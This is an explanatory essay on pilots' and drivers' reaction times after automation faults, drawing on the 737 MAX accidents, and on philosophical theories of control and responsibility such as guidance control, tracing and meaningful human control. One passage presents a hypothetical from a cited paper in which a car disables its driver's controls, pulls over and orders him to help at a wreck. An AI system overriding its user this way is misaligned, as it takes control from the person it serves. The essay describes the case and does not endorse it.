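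Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice if MCAS acted when it should not. According to JATR, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in the 4 seconds before a pilot responded it would move 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) adds that Boeing expected pilots to correct the trim immediately, recognise a continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and that class determined how strict the design's safety requirements would be.

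Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. In the real failures, a false sensor reading also set off several warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one problem with one clear symptom.

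The NTSB compares three flights on which this happened. On the first, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and then switched it off and left it off. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight, which they completed.

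The same aircraft crashed on its next flight, on 29 October 2018, with a different crew. MCAS first moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds, or about 2.7 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second. The crew corrected it with the switches on the control wheel, but whenever they stopped, MCAS could start again after 5 seconds. It did so more than 20 times in the last 6 minutes of automatic movements, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

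The Ethiopian Airlines crew that crashed on 10 March 2019 had more information in principle, because after the first crash the FAA had ordered a fuller description of the fault and the procedure. The first nose-down movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to correct the trim about 3 seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times as long as Boeing had assumed, though he may have been pulling on the control column before then.

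The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim after the second movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. With the electric trim off, they could correct this only with the hand wheel, which JATR points out becomes harder to turn as speed rises and the stabiliser moves further out of position. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were on again. MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

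Slow reactions alone do not explain the two accidents. The Lion Air crew reacted repeatedly for 6 minutes but did not make the one response that would have stopped the problem, and no assumption about the first 4 seconds could have predicted that. The Ethiopian crew found that response, but by then the aircraft's trim and speed made it much harder to complete.

The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but one success is weak evidence of what most crews would do. Even that crew needed several movements to identify the problem. The NTSB found that none of the three crews that met the fault responded as Boeing had assumed, so that assumption is a poor standard for judging whether any of them was to blame.

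### What regulators have changed

The US Congress responded with a law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new or amended airliner design must show that it used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. Test data or another technical method must support these assumptions, which must also reflect the scientific consensus among experts. The law does not set a number of seconds, and the requirement applies only after the FAA issues a related set of regulations.

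Replacing the old figures has taken longer. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reported that the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, in an audit of the 737 MAX's certification, recommended updating the guidance on pilots' reaction times. The FAA aimed to do this by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. DOT OIG's online entry for the audit, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, lists two recommendations as still open. Neither concerns reaction times, which suggests that the Inspector General considers the recommendation about them settled.

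The quality of new guidance will depend on the measurements behind it. A further Transportation Department review found that the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. Tests run with manufacturers also need independent scrutiny. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, while the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

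The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) recommends measuring response times for each kind of failure, using representative pilots in realistic conditions that include surprise (*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, 2023). Manufacturers could still start from a standard figure, but they would have to validate it. GAMA's follow-up, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), covers how many pilots to test and what training they should have.

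The FAA has also required changes to the aircraft. Before certifying the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it required updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). Other versions of the 737 MAX will need a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which supplements the sensors, and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the 737 MAX-10, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*. These changes are more promising than a better estimate of reaction time because they remove some of the confusion that made the pilots' task so hard.

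### What carries over to driving

Of the findings about pilots, the effect of expectation applies best to drivers. Landman's pilots and the drivers who hit an inflatable car on a Swedish test track all expected the wrong thing, and had to correct that expectation before they could respond well. The 2-second delay in the stall experiment also suggests that the 1 second Mole and colleagues added for drivers who do not expect a steering failure was not extreme. The difference between test pilots and airline pilots resembles the one between California's professional test drivers and ordinary motorists.

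Pilots and drivers differ most clearly in their training. Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, while most drivers have never rehearsed a takeover. If surprise disrupts a procedure that professionals practised minutes earlier, it would be unreasonable to expect a driver to carry out a similarly complicated one from memory. The pilots in Beringer and Harris's studies were closer to drivers in their training on the automation itself, although half of those in the second study held airline transport licences. US rules at the time let general-aviation pilots use an autopilot without specific training, and the pilots in the second study had last received such training a median of three years earlier.

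An airliner also has a second pilot, who can read a checklist or question a controller while the first keeps flying. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. A driver usually has to steer, look and diagnose the problem alone. The second pilot is only a partial safeguard, though, since both aircraft that crashed had a full crew.

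Height gives pilots time that drivers do not have. A pilot who takes 8.5 seconds to disconnect an autopilot at a safe altitude may lose nothing, but a car at 100 km/h covers 236 metres in that time. Pilots lose this advantage close to the ground, and both 737 MAX aircraft got into trouble shortly after take-off. Pilots' takeover times should therefore not become time limits for drivers, and a minimum warning time written for road vehicles would not suit aircraft.

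Failures in the air are rarer but often more complex. An aircraft cannot pull over and stop, so its crew may have to find out what is wrong while flying. Airline pilots took 43 seconds to deal with unreliable airspeed, probably spending most of that time on diagnosis, whereas a driver approaching a stopped lorry has no comparable problem to diagnose. The violent roll is a better comparison with driving, because the danger was obvious and the remedy simple. Pilots took a median of 3.1 seconds, close to the times that drivers take after a takeover request.

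Some failures on the road resemble a runaway trim in that the obvious response does not fix them. One example is phantom braking, which most of Paula's drivers failed to cancel. The driver needs time to work out what the car is doing, but may have almost none if a lorry is close behind.

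## What do reasons-responsiveness theories say control is?

On the best-known reasons-responsiveness theory, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and if that way of deciding is sensitive enough to reasons. Philosophers test this sensitivity by imagining that the person had a good reason to act differently and asking whether they would have done so. They rarely say how many seconds the person has to respond, although for someone supervising a car this can determine whether they had control.

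### Guidance control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) call this kind of control "guidance control". They distinguish it from regulative control, the ability to do something else instead.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why some philosophers think responsibility needs only guidance control. Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to. Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon in this story, would have made Zappa play if he had shown any sign of refusing, but never has to step in. Zappa could not have avoided playing, yet he seems to have played freely. Philosophers call stories like this Frankfurt cases, after Harry Frankfurt, who published the idea in 1969.

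Frankfurt cases also explain why Fischer and Ravizza focus on what they call the mechanism, the part of a person's psychology that actually produces the action. If Jimi Hendrix had asked Zappa to pick up a guitar, Garcia would have intervened and Zappa would have kept playing the banjo. Zappa as a whole person in that situation was therefore not responsive to reasons. Fischer instead considers only the mechanism and imagines Hendrix making the request without Garcia intervening. Zappa would then have picked up the guitar, so the mechanism was responsive. In a car, the mechanism might be careful watching, or a habit of glancing up now and then.

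The mechanism also has to be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They have to see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and base both beliefs on evidence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin for the result, because they chose to rely on a random procedure.

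A driver who switches on a Level 2 system, knowing that it needs supervision, is in a similar position. The condition is harder to apply to a driver who sincerely thinks that the car is now responsible. Critics object that people could escape responsibility just by failing to see themselves as responsible, even though others often blame them for that failure. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes this objection, which Fischer and Ravizza reject. The objection matters for automation because the drivers who trust a system most may be the least inclined to see a crash as their own doing.

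### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza reject two simple standards for how responsive a mechanism must be. If people had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, because they all ignored a sufficient reason not to. If acting on a single reason were enough, people whose responses made no sense would count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call the second the problem of strange patterns, according to *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*.

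Their middle position, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Receptivity must be regular, in that the reasons a person would recognise must include some moral ones and form a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's values and beliefs could understand. Reactivity can be weak, requiring only one possible situation in which the person, acting on the same mechanism, has a sufficient reason to do something else and does it.

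The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both standards with Matilda, who is thoroughly enjoying a dance. She would not stop waltzing for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, she would not understand money as a reason and would fail the receptivity test. Suppose instead that she would stop for $1,000 or more, but would keep dancing after hearing that her mother was badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to go and help. She would recognise that reason without acting on it, but she would still have guidance control because she would stop for the money.

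Fischer and Ravizza hold that a reaction in one possible situation is enough, because a mechanism that can react to one good reason can react to any reason the person recognises through it. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that responsibility requires reactions in more than one possible situation.

Philosophers also disagree about when a mechanism stays the same. Fischer and Ravizza describe Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug and would refuse it only if a very strong reason gave him much more energy or focus. They say Brown would then be acting on a different mechanism, so his refusal would show nothing about the ordinary one. Critics reply that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to tell whether the mechanism has changed. The same difficulty arises with a drowsy driver who would brake if a passenger screamed. The scream is a reason to brake, but it also wakes the driver.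 If it produces a new mechanism, the driver's reaction doesn't show that the drowsy one was responsive.

### Testing one supervising driver

Suppose a driver is supervising a Level 2 car at 100 km/h, with eyes on the road and hands in their lap. The car in front changes lanes and reveals a stopped lorry 6 seconds ahead. The driver sees it, assumes their car will slow down, and never brakes.

The first step is to identify the mechanism. It could be described broadly, as "watching the road and deciding when to step in", or narrowly, as "watching the road while confident that the car will cope". The choice could matter, because confidence distinguished the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track from those who didn't. But even among those who reported high trust, 25 of 46 avoided the obstacle, so drivers often respond under the narrow description too. These are other people's responses,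 so they only suggest what this driver could have done. The steering experiment by Mole and colleagues helps a little, because it suggests that a driver who fails once may well succeed another time.

The second step is to hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. This driver would presumably see a pedestrian, a fallen tree or a takeover request as a reason to brake, which is an understandable pattern. It would be strange to brake for a lorry but not for a van.

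The last step is to ask whether the driver would act on at least one of these reasons. Almost any licensed driver would brake after a clear takeover request, so the driver passes this test and had guidance control over letting the car continue. However, failing to brake is an omission, and omissions may have to meet a further condition.

The test seems too easy to pass. McKenna and Paul Russell have pointed out that if determinism is true, meaning that earlier causes fix everything people do, a wrongdoer would ignore the same reason every time the same situation arose. Yet the theory says the wrongdoer had control because they would react to some other reason. A driver who would brake after a takeover request would count as having control, but the driver is blamed for not braking when there was no request. The experiments on silent failures give a practical ground for the same worry, because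 many people who would respond to a request do not respond to the obstacle alone.

### The person or the mechanism?

The more natural version of the theory applies the test to the whole person instead of the mechanism. Frankfurt cases are the main argument against it, because Zappa could not have responded to Hendrix with Garcia standing by. A defender can reply that Zappa still has the capacity to respond to reasons, and that Garcia is only ready to stop him from using it.

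The two versions can give different verdicts on a distracted driver, such as the one in San Antonio. Suppose his mechanism in the last few seconds was a habit of following the directions on his screen while trusting the car. He might then have missed a fire engine as easily as a Honda, which would make the habit barely receptive to reasons on the road. On the mechanism version, he may have lacked guidance control in those seconds, so any blame would have to rest on his earlier decision to divide his attention. Philosophers call this tracing. The usual example is a drunk driver, who cannot respond properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. On the whole-person version, the San Antonio driver could have looked up at any time, and failing to use that capacity may be enough for blame.

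Susan Wolf also ties blame to the person's abilities. She argues that people can deserve praise for a good action even if they could not have done otherwise, but that it is unreasonable to blame someone who was unable to act as reason required. By this reasoning, a driver who had only half a second to avoid a crash would not deserve blame for failing to brake.

Carolina Sartorio (2016) argues that a theory based on what actually happened does not need mechanisms. She counts the absence of a reason among the causes of an action. For example, Zappa played the banjo partly because nobody asked him to stop. This fits silent failures well. The supervising driver left the car alone partly because no takeover request came, and an account of how the driver was responding to reasons should include that absence.

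### Degrees of responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks, although they accept that blame comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012) argue in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that responsibility also comes in degrees, because people can be more or less responsive to reasons.

Coates and Swenson compare two friends who break a promise to collect someone from the airport. Marcia is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wants to watch a favourite film. Either would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. But Thomas would also have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the film had not been on, whereas only something drastic would have moved Marcia. Coates and Swenson measure this difference by how similar the actual world is to the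 nearest possible world in which the person acts on a sufficient reason, and they hold that the person is more responsible the closer that world is.

Receptivity also varies. In another of their examples, a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old each rob a shop, and neither would have done it if they had noticed a security camera. The teenager is less responsible because people of that age grasp fewer moral reasons and apply them less consistently. People can also be especially receptive within one field, as a wine expert is to differences that most drinkers miss.

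Drivers differ in both receptivity and reactivity. Experienced drivers anticipate more hidden hazards than inexperienced ones, so a novice who misses a clue is less receptive than an experienced driver who misses the same one, and deserves less blame. As for reactivity, one driver might have braked if the lorry's hazard lights had been on, while another was so tired that only a blaring horn would have made them brake. The first was closer to braking and is more responsible for not doing so, unless the second is to blame for driving while tired.

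### How long do the imagined cases last?

The people in these examples have plenty of time. Matilda can think about the money for as long as she likes, and Thomas has the length of a film to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in passing that the theory needs amending for actions on the spur of the moment. For drivers, though, whether they count as having control can depend on how long the imagined case lasts.

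Suppose a driver always starts braking 3 seconds after a stopped lorry comes into view. (Real drivers often react faster when a danger is closer, but a fixed time makes the point clearer.) To stop in time at 100 km/h, the driver has to start braking firmly at least 2.3 seconds before they would hit the lorry, so it has to come into view at least 5.3 seconds before they would hit it.

| Time available in the imagined case | What the driver does | Result |
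|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Brakes with 7 s left | Stops far short of the lorry |
| 6 s | Brakes with 3 s left | Stops about 19 m short |
| 4 s | Brakes with 1 s left | Hits the lorry at about 75 km/h |
| 2 s | Does not brake in time | Hits the lorry at 100 km/h |

Now suppose the driver actually had 2 seconds. Whether the driver had guidance control depends on how long the imagined case may last, even though the driver's psychology is the same either way. If it may last 10 seconds, the driver brakes in it, and weak reactivity requires only one such reaction, so the driver had guidance control. If it must also last 2 seconds, the driver would not have braked for a lorry, a child or anything else, and so had no guidance control.

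The 4-second case also raises the question of what counts as reacting. The driver brakes for a good reason but still hits the lorry. This driver has control over braking but not over whether there is a collision, so the result of the test can depend on which of the two is being tested.

The test should not allow the driver extra time, because the shortage of time is why the driver does not brake before the impact. One argument for allowing it is that the test concerns the mechanism, and the distance to the lorry is not part of the driver's mind. The shortage of time might then seem to be an outside obstacle like Garcia, whom Fischer removes from the imagined case. But Garcia never does anything, so he plays no part in what actually happens. Coates and Swenson make a similar distinction when they measure how close one possible world is to another. They compare the causes that led to the action,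 which here would include the available time, and ignore facts that are causally isolated from it, such as a demon who never intervenes.

Allowing extra time also makes the test nearly useless for judging a particular response. Almost everyone with a driving licence would brake for a lorry given 10 seconds' notice, so the test would show only that the person is fit to drive. A better test of whether someone controlled what happened in 2 seconds varies the reason and keeps the 2 seconds. On that test, though, a driver who had so little time because they were speeding lacks control at the critical moment, and any blame has to be traced back to their choice of speed.

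The same choice affects degrees of responsibility. Suppose one driver needed 0.2 more seconds to stop and another needed 3 more. If a theory allows extra time, the first driver was close to stopping, because a world in which the lorry appears 0.2 seconds sooner is very like the actual one. The first driver is therefore more responsible than the second, although neither could have stopped. If it holds the time fixed, that odd result disappears, but the two drivers no longer differ in how responsible they are for failing to stop. Degrees are more useful for comparing drivers who did have enough time.

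A more precise account of the mechanism might not settle the matter. Ishtiyaque Haji proposes holding fixed the desire that led to the action, what gave that desire its strength, and the person's values. All three could be the same whether the driver has 2 seconds or 10.

### Meaningful human control

The theories described so far concern a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to people who act through automated systems, in order to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it was. It requires more than a person's involvement, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not control the process in the way that responsibility requires.

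They propose two necessary conditions for control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes both the people and the technology, and the reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as the user.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person's belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if the fact were true and would not hold it if the fact were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was tracking snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

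Both halves of the condition matter for a car's brakes, which should engage if there is a vehicle in the lane and not if there is none. The San Antonio crash shows how these requirements can conflict. At high speed, Ford's cruise control avoided braking for vehicles that were not there, but as a result it also failed to brake for some real ones.

The second condition, tracing, applies the reasoning about the drunk driver to groups. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets both requirements if the programmers know the system's limits but think the users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

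The San Antonio crash comes close to this, because Ford knew about the cruise control's limit at high speed but did not mention it in the manual. Whether the driver understood enough depends on how much detail the condition requires. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can suit different technologies.

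Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracing to a pilot whose aircraft has a system that steers it away from other aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system but can override it. The pilot's main responsibility is to check, before relying on the system, that it will allow them to do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if they could no longer prevent it. Responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors if they did not do everything reasonable and the pilot did. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

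Tracing therefore allows a person to be responsible without having had time to act, but only if they had an earlier opportunity. It also limits the jobs that a company can fairly give to a supervisor. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not be enough to satisfy the condition. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act on that responsibility. A car that leaves its driver half a second to prevent a crash does not make this feasible, even with instructions in the owner's manual to stay alert.

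### Cars with two driving modes

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply tracking to cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They start from a model by the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning (such as choosing a route), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking), and operational control (such as steering and braking). They arrange people's reasons on a similar scale. Proximal reasons, like the intention to brake now, are simple and close to the car's movement. Distal reasons, like the plan to get home safely, are further from it, and laws and social values are further still.

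Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it did not respond to his wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry and could not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull over. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, if it makes the car respond better to what people want overall.

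Two invented cases illustrate a car that gives distal reasons priority. Lucy insists on driving manually through thick fog, and her car gently steers round a wreck in her lane before she knows it is there. John is using the autopilot when he reaches the same wreck. He tries to accelerate past because he is tired and does not want to help, but the car disables his controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist. John's case shows that a system can follow society's reasons against the driver's wishes, though Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say that cars should do this.

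### Tracking without time to act

On this view, a system can track human reasons even when the driver has no time to act. Lucy wants to get home safely, and the car serves that purpose when she cannot react in time. This is plausible as a claim about the system, but passengers on a train also get what they want without deciding when it brakes.

Tracking is much less plausible as a measure of the driver's own control. Suppose two drivers each come upon a wreck with 1 second left, and one car steers round it while the other does not. The first car tracks its driver's reasons and the second does not, but the drivers do the same thing and have the same opportunity. If tracking measured the driver's control, the first driver would have more of it because of what the car did. Neither driver deserves praise or blame for that second. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can accept this, because they are describing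 control over a whole traffic system and do not claim that tracking is enough for responsibility. But good tracking then cannot justify blaming a driver who had no time.

Their treatment of delay points to the same gap. The scale orders reasons by how closely they relate to an action, but it does not account for whether there is time to act on them. They give the example of a vehicle on Mars that follows steering commands from Earth about 14 minutes late. They say a delay like this does not affect the scale, because it does not change which reasons are proximal and which are distal. But it can prevent a proximal reason from making any difference. If the vehicle is 10 minutes from a crater when the operator decides to steer away, the command will arrive too late.

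Veluwenkamp (2022) raises two further problems in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The first is that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain together with a desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as actual rain. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires normative ones. A person with an irresistible craving for a drug has plenty of motivating reasons to take it, but lacks control because they cannot act on the facts that count against taking it. The difference matters when a driver intends to carry straight on because they wrongly think the lane is clear, when in fact a lorry is blocking it. A car that tracked the driver's intention would hit the lorry, while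 one that tracked the normative reason would brake.

The second problem is that normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason applies equally to everyone, so tracking those reasons cannot show whether the driver, the designer or somebody else is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to keep tracking as a standard for good design and use only tracing to determine who is responsible.

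A defender of tracking could reply that a supervising driver has a special reason to prevent a crash because they agreed to watch the car. But that is a reason for the driver to watch and intervene, and a car that brakes by itself does neither on the driver's behalf. Veluwenkamp's solution therefore suits cases with only seconds available. It focuses on what a particular person understood and could do, including before the emergency.

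Measuring that is difficult. Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, combines simulator experiments with studies of people's experiences of partly automated cars. Records of driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in specific events, but Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. A recorder might show that a driver braked and the car slowed, but not whether the driver understood the car's limits or felt responsible for what it did.

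Suryana also argues that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. This is a thesis for debate and goes beyond what the experiments could establish, but it fits the Swedish result that all the drivers who crashed had high trust in the car. If it is right, every uneventful hour with a Level 2 system makes it harder for the driver to accept responsibility in the way tracing requires.

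## Can an action taken within seconds be a response to reasons?

A quick action can be a response to reasons, provided the person would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Skilled people often meet this condition without deliberating. Someone who grabs the wheel in fright usually does not meet it. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may respond to the stopped lorry ahead but not to the cyclist alongside. Even people who respond to reasons very reliably sometimes make mistakes, and it is hard to say whether they had control over those.

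### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Fischer and Ravizza's account of responding to reasons extends to mechanisms that involve no reflection, because a person can recognise a reason without weighing it against others. If responding required thinking the reason over, hardly any emergency takeover would qualify. Setman points out in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2022), however, that Fischer and Ravizza mostly describe a person who judges a reason sufficient, chooses accordingly and then acts.

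There is also a general argument that acting for a reason cannot always require deliberation. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. If every action done for a reason needed earlier deliberation, that deliberation would need deliberation before it, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to act for some reasons without deliberating first. Deliberation is then a tool for difficult cases, and a driver who brakes for a child without thinking can still be braking because of the child. The argument does not show which quick actions are done for reasons.

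Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, uses research on the brain to argue that intuition comes from a flexible learning system, whereas many psychologists describe gut reactions as crude, push-button responses. Setman explains the two kinds of learning involved. In model-free learning, an animal attaches a value to an action in a certain situation. A rat that once found cheese by turning right out of a red room feels an urge to turn right whenever it is in a red room. In model-based learning, the rat builds a map of the maze, including where the cheese is. Neither kind has to be conscious, and both can guide the rat well while the maze stays the same. When something changes, a model-based learner can adjust at once, whereas a model-free learner may, for example, keep pressing a lever for food when it is no longer hungry.

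The philosopher Joshua Greene objects to Railton's optimism about intuition, arguing that even a sophisticated learner goes wrong if its experience is unrepresentative. Supervising automation provides this kind of experience. Every time the car slows for traffic by itself, the driver learns that doing nothing works, without experiencing the rare case in which it doesn't. The half-hour of faultless automated driving before the Swedish obstacle test may have given some drivers the mistaken intuition that they didn't need to act.

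### Habits and plans made in advance

Drivers do much of their driving automatically, and they are still responsible for it. In *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, Schlosser gives the example of a driver who forgets to indicate before overtaking on a motorway and causes an accident. The driver never consciously decided not to indicate. But anyone able to drive can consciously operate the indicator, so the driver may be fully responsible, even if not indicating was a habit. In Schlosser's view, responsibility requires only the ability to exercise conscious control at the time, whether or not the person uses it.

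Some skilled movements are too fast even for that. Schlosser imagines a sharpshooter who can hit a moving target only by letting the trigger finger act automatically. The sharpshooter doesn't consciously control the exact moment of firing but does control whether to begin the sequence, and that seems to be enough for responsibility.

A driver can also decide what to do before an emergency begins. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan to do something when a certain cue appears, and a meta-analysis that Schlosser cites found that such plans have a medium-to-strong effect on behaviour. Suppose a Level 3 driver resolves to put the phone down and look at the road as soon as the chime sounds. When the driver later does so within a second, the movement carries out a decision that the driver had plenty of time to make. Such plans suit takeover requests better than silent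 failures, because the driver has to know the cue in advance.

### How fast can people think?

Conscious thought may also be faster than it seems. In *How Fast Can You Think?*, Barbara Gail Montero describes an emergency-room nurse who had three minutes' notice that a pregnant woman with gunshot wounds was coming in. In that time the nurse called for intubation, scans, anaesthesia and surgery, as well as sonography and the labour and delivery team. The last two requests are good evidence that she was responding to this patient's condition, since she presumably would not have made them for a gunshot victim who was not pregnant.

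Three minutes is far longer than a takeover, but Montero also tested people under much greater time pressure. Four strong chess players thought aloud during games in which each side had one minute for all its moves, or 1.5 seconds a move in a 40-move game. The players expected talking to slow them down too much, but they talked almost without a pause, in fragments about what they might play and how the opponent might reply. They beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones, and felt they had played at least as well as usual.

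This is weak evidence about thought in general, because there were only four players and they judged their own performance. Montero also raises the possibility that talking made them conscious of reasoning that would normally be unconscious. But their moves depended on the position in either case, so the experiment suggests that experts can respond to fairly complicated reasons in a second or two.

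### What a returning driver lacks

The chess players had followed the game from the beginning and made half the moves themselves. A different master who walked up mid-game and had 1.5 seconds to move would probably make a legal move with little connection to the position. A driver who looks up from a screen is in much the same situation and needs several seconds just to find out where the other cars are.

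*Skill and Sensitivity to Reasons* (Shepherd, 2021) divides the handling of reasons into five phases: finding the relevant considerations, recognising them as reasons, assessing their strength, committing to a response and carrying it out. A skilled person can complete all five almost instantly and without effort. The phases help to explain why attentive and distracted drivers differ in an emergency. A driver who has been following the traffic has already done most of the finding before the emergency begins, while a distracted driver has to start from nothing and can save time only by leaving something out, such as checking the mirror.

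In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu argues that people must attend to a reason to act on it, and calls the readiness to attend "attunement". A driver absorbed in a film has little attunement to the road. An attentive Level 2 driver has more, but may be readier to notice a steering fault than to recognize that they have to deal with a stopped car.

Practice only partly solves the problem. It makes people faster by tying a response more closely to a familiar cue, but Shepherd argues that this also makes them less flexible. They may respond to the cue without recognising what makes it a reason in this particular situation. This is often reasonable, because someone who stopped to assess everything would act too late. The lack of flexibility matters more in unusual situations, and automation failures are unusual for almost every driver. Drivers have at least practised braking for an obstacle straight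 ahead when driving manually, which may be why distracted drivers in the study by Kuehn and colleagues braked no later than manual drivers. Few have comparable practice in working out why a car is braking when nothing is in its way.

Reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, are at the far end. According to Schlosser, the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in the United States, treats reflexes as involuntary but habitual movements as voluntary. This distinction is sensible because people can usually override a habit if they notice a reason to, but a reflex is over before they could.

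### Varying the reasons

We can test whether a quick action was a response to a particular reason by asking whether the same driver, given the same number of seconds, would have acted differently if only that reason had changed. For example, would a driver who swerved into the next lane still have done so if there had been a cyclist in it?

The driver must have been able to notice the change before it was too late to alter the movement. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* (Storrs-Fox, 2025) describes a woman, Laura, who punches a man. A decision takes something like 200 milliseconds to affect her movements, so she can still stop the punch 300 milliseconds before it lands, but not 10 milliseconds before. A car at 100 km/h covers about 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds, so it would be unfair to call a swerve insensitive to reasons because the driver did not cancel it for a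 cyclist who appeared a moment after it began.

The table applies the test to three responses, with the answers one would expect from a typical driver.

| Response | A change that would alter it | A change that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at an alarm before looking | The alarm does not sound | The alarm is false, or a lorry is close behind |
| Swerving without looking | The lane ahead is clear | A cyclist is in the next lane |
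| Seeing the hazard but trusting the car | The driver knows the car will not brake | There is no hazard |

A driver who brakes at an alarm before looking is responding to the alarm, not to the obstacle. This can still be a response to a good reason, because an alarm that is usually right is evidence of danger. But if the driver would have braked just as hard at the sound of a bottle falling off the back seat, the braking would not be a response to a good reason. The braking also doesn't respond to what is behind the car. Some of Paula's drivers braked at a false collision warning with a lorry close behind.

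The swerve is partly a response to reasons, because the driver would have stayed in the lane if the road had been clear. But the driver would have swerved whether or not the cyclist was there, and so neither chose to endanger the cyclist nor controlled whether the swerve was safe. The driver may still be at fault for not looking, but only if there was time to look.

The driver who trusts the car and does nothing is the most difficult case. The inaction can depend on a reason even though it looks like a complete failure to respond, since the driver would also have done nothing on an empty road. Most of the Swedish drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and a driver who had known that it would not brake would almost certainly have braked. The inaction therefore depended on a reason, though a mistaken one. Any fault lies mainly in what the driver believed and whether that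 belief was reasonable. Lack of control is a less convincing excuse here than for the swerve.

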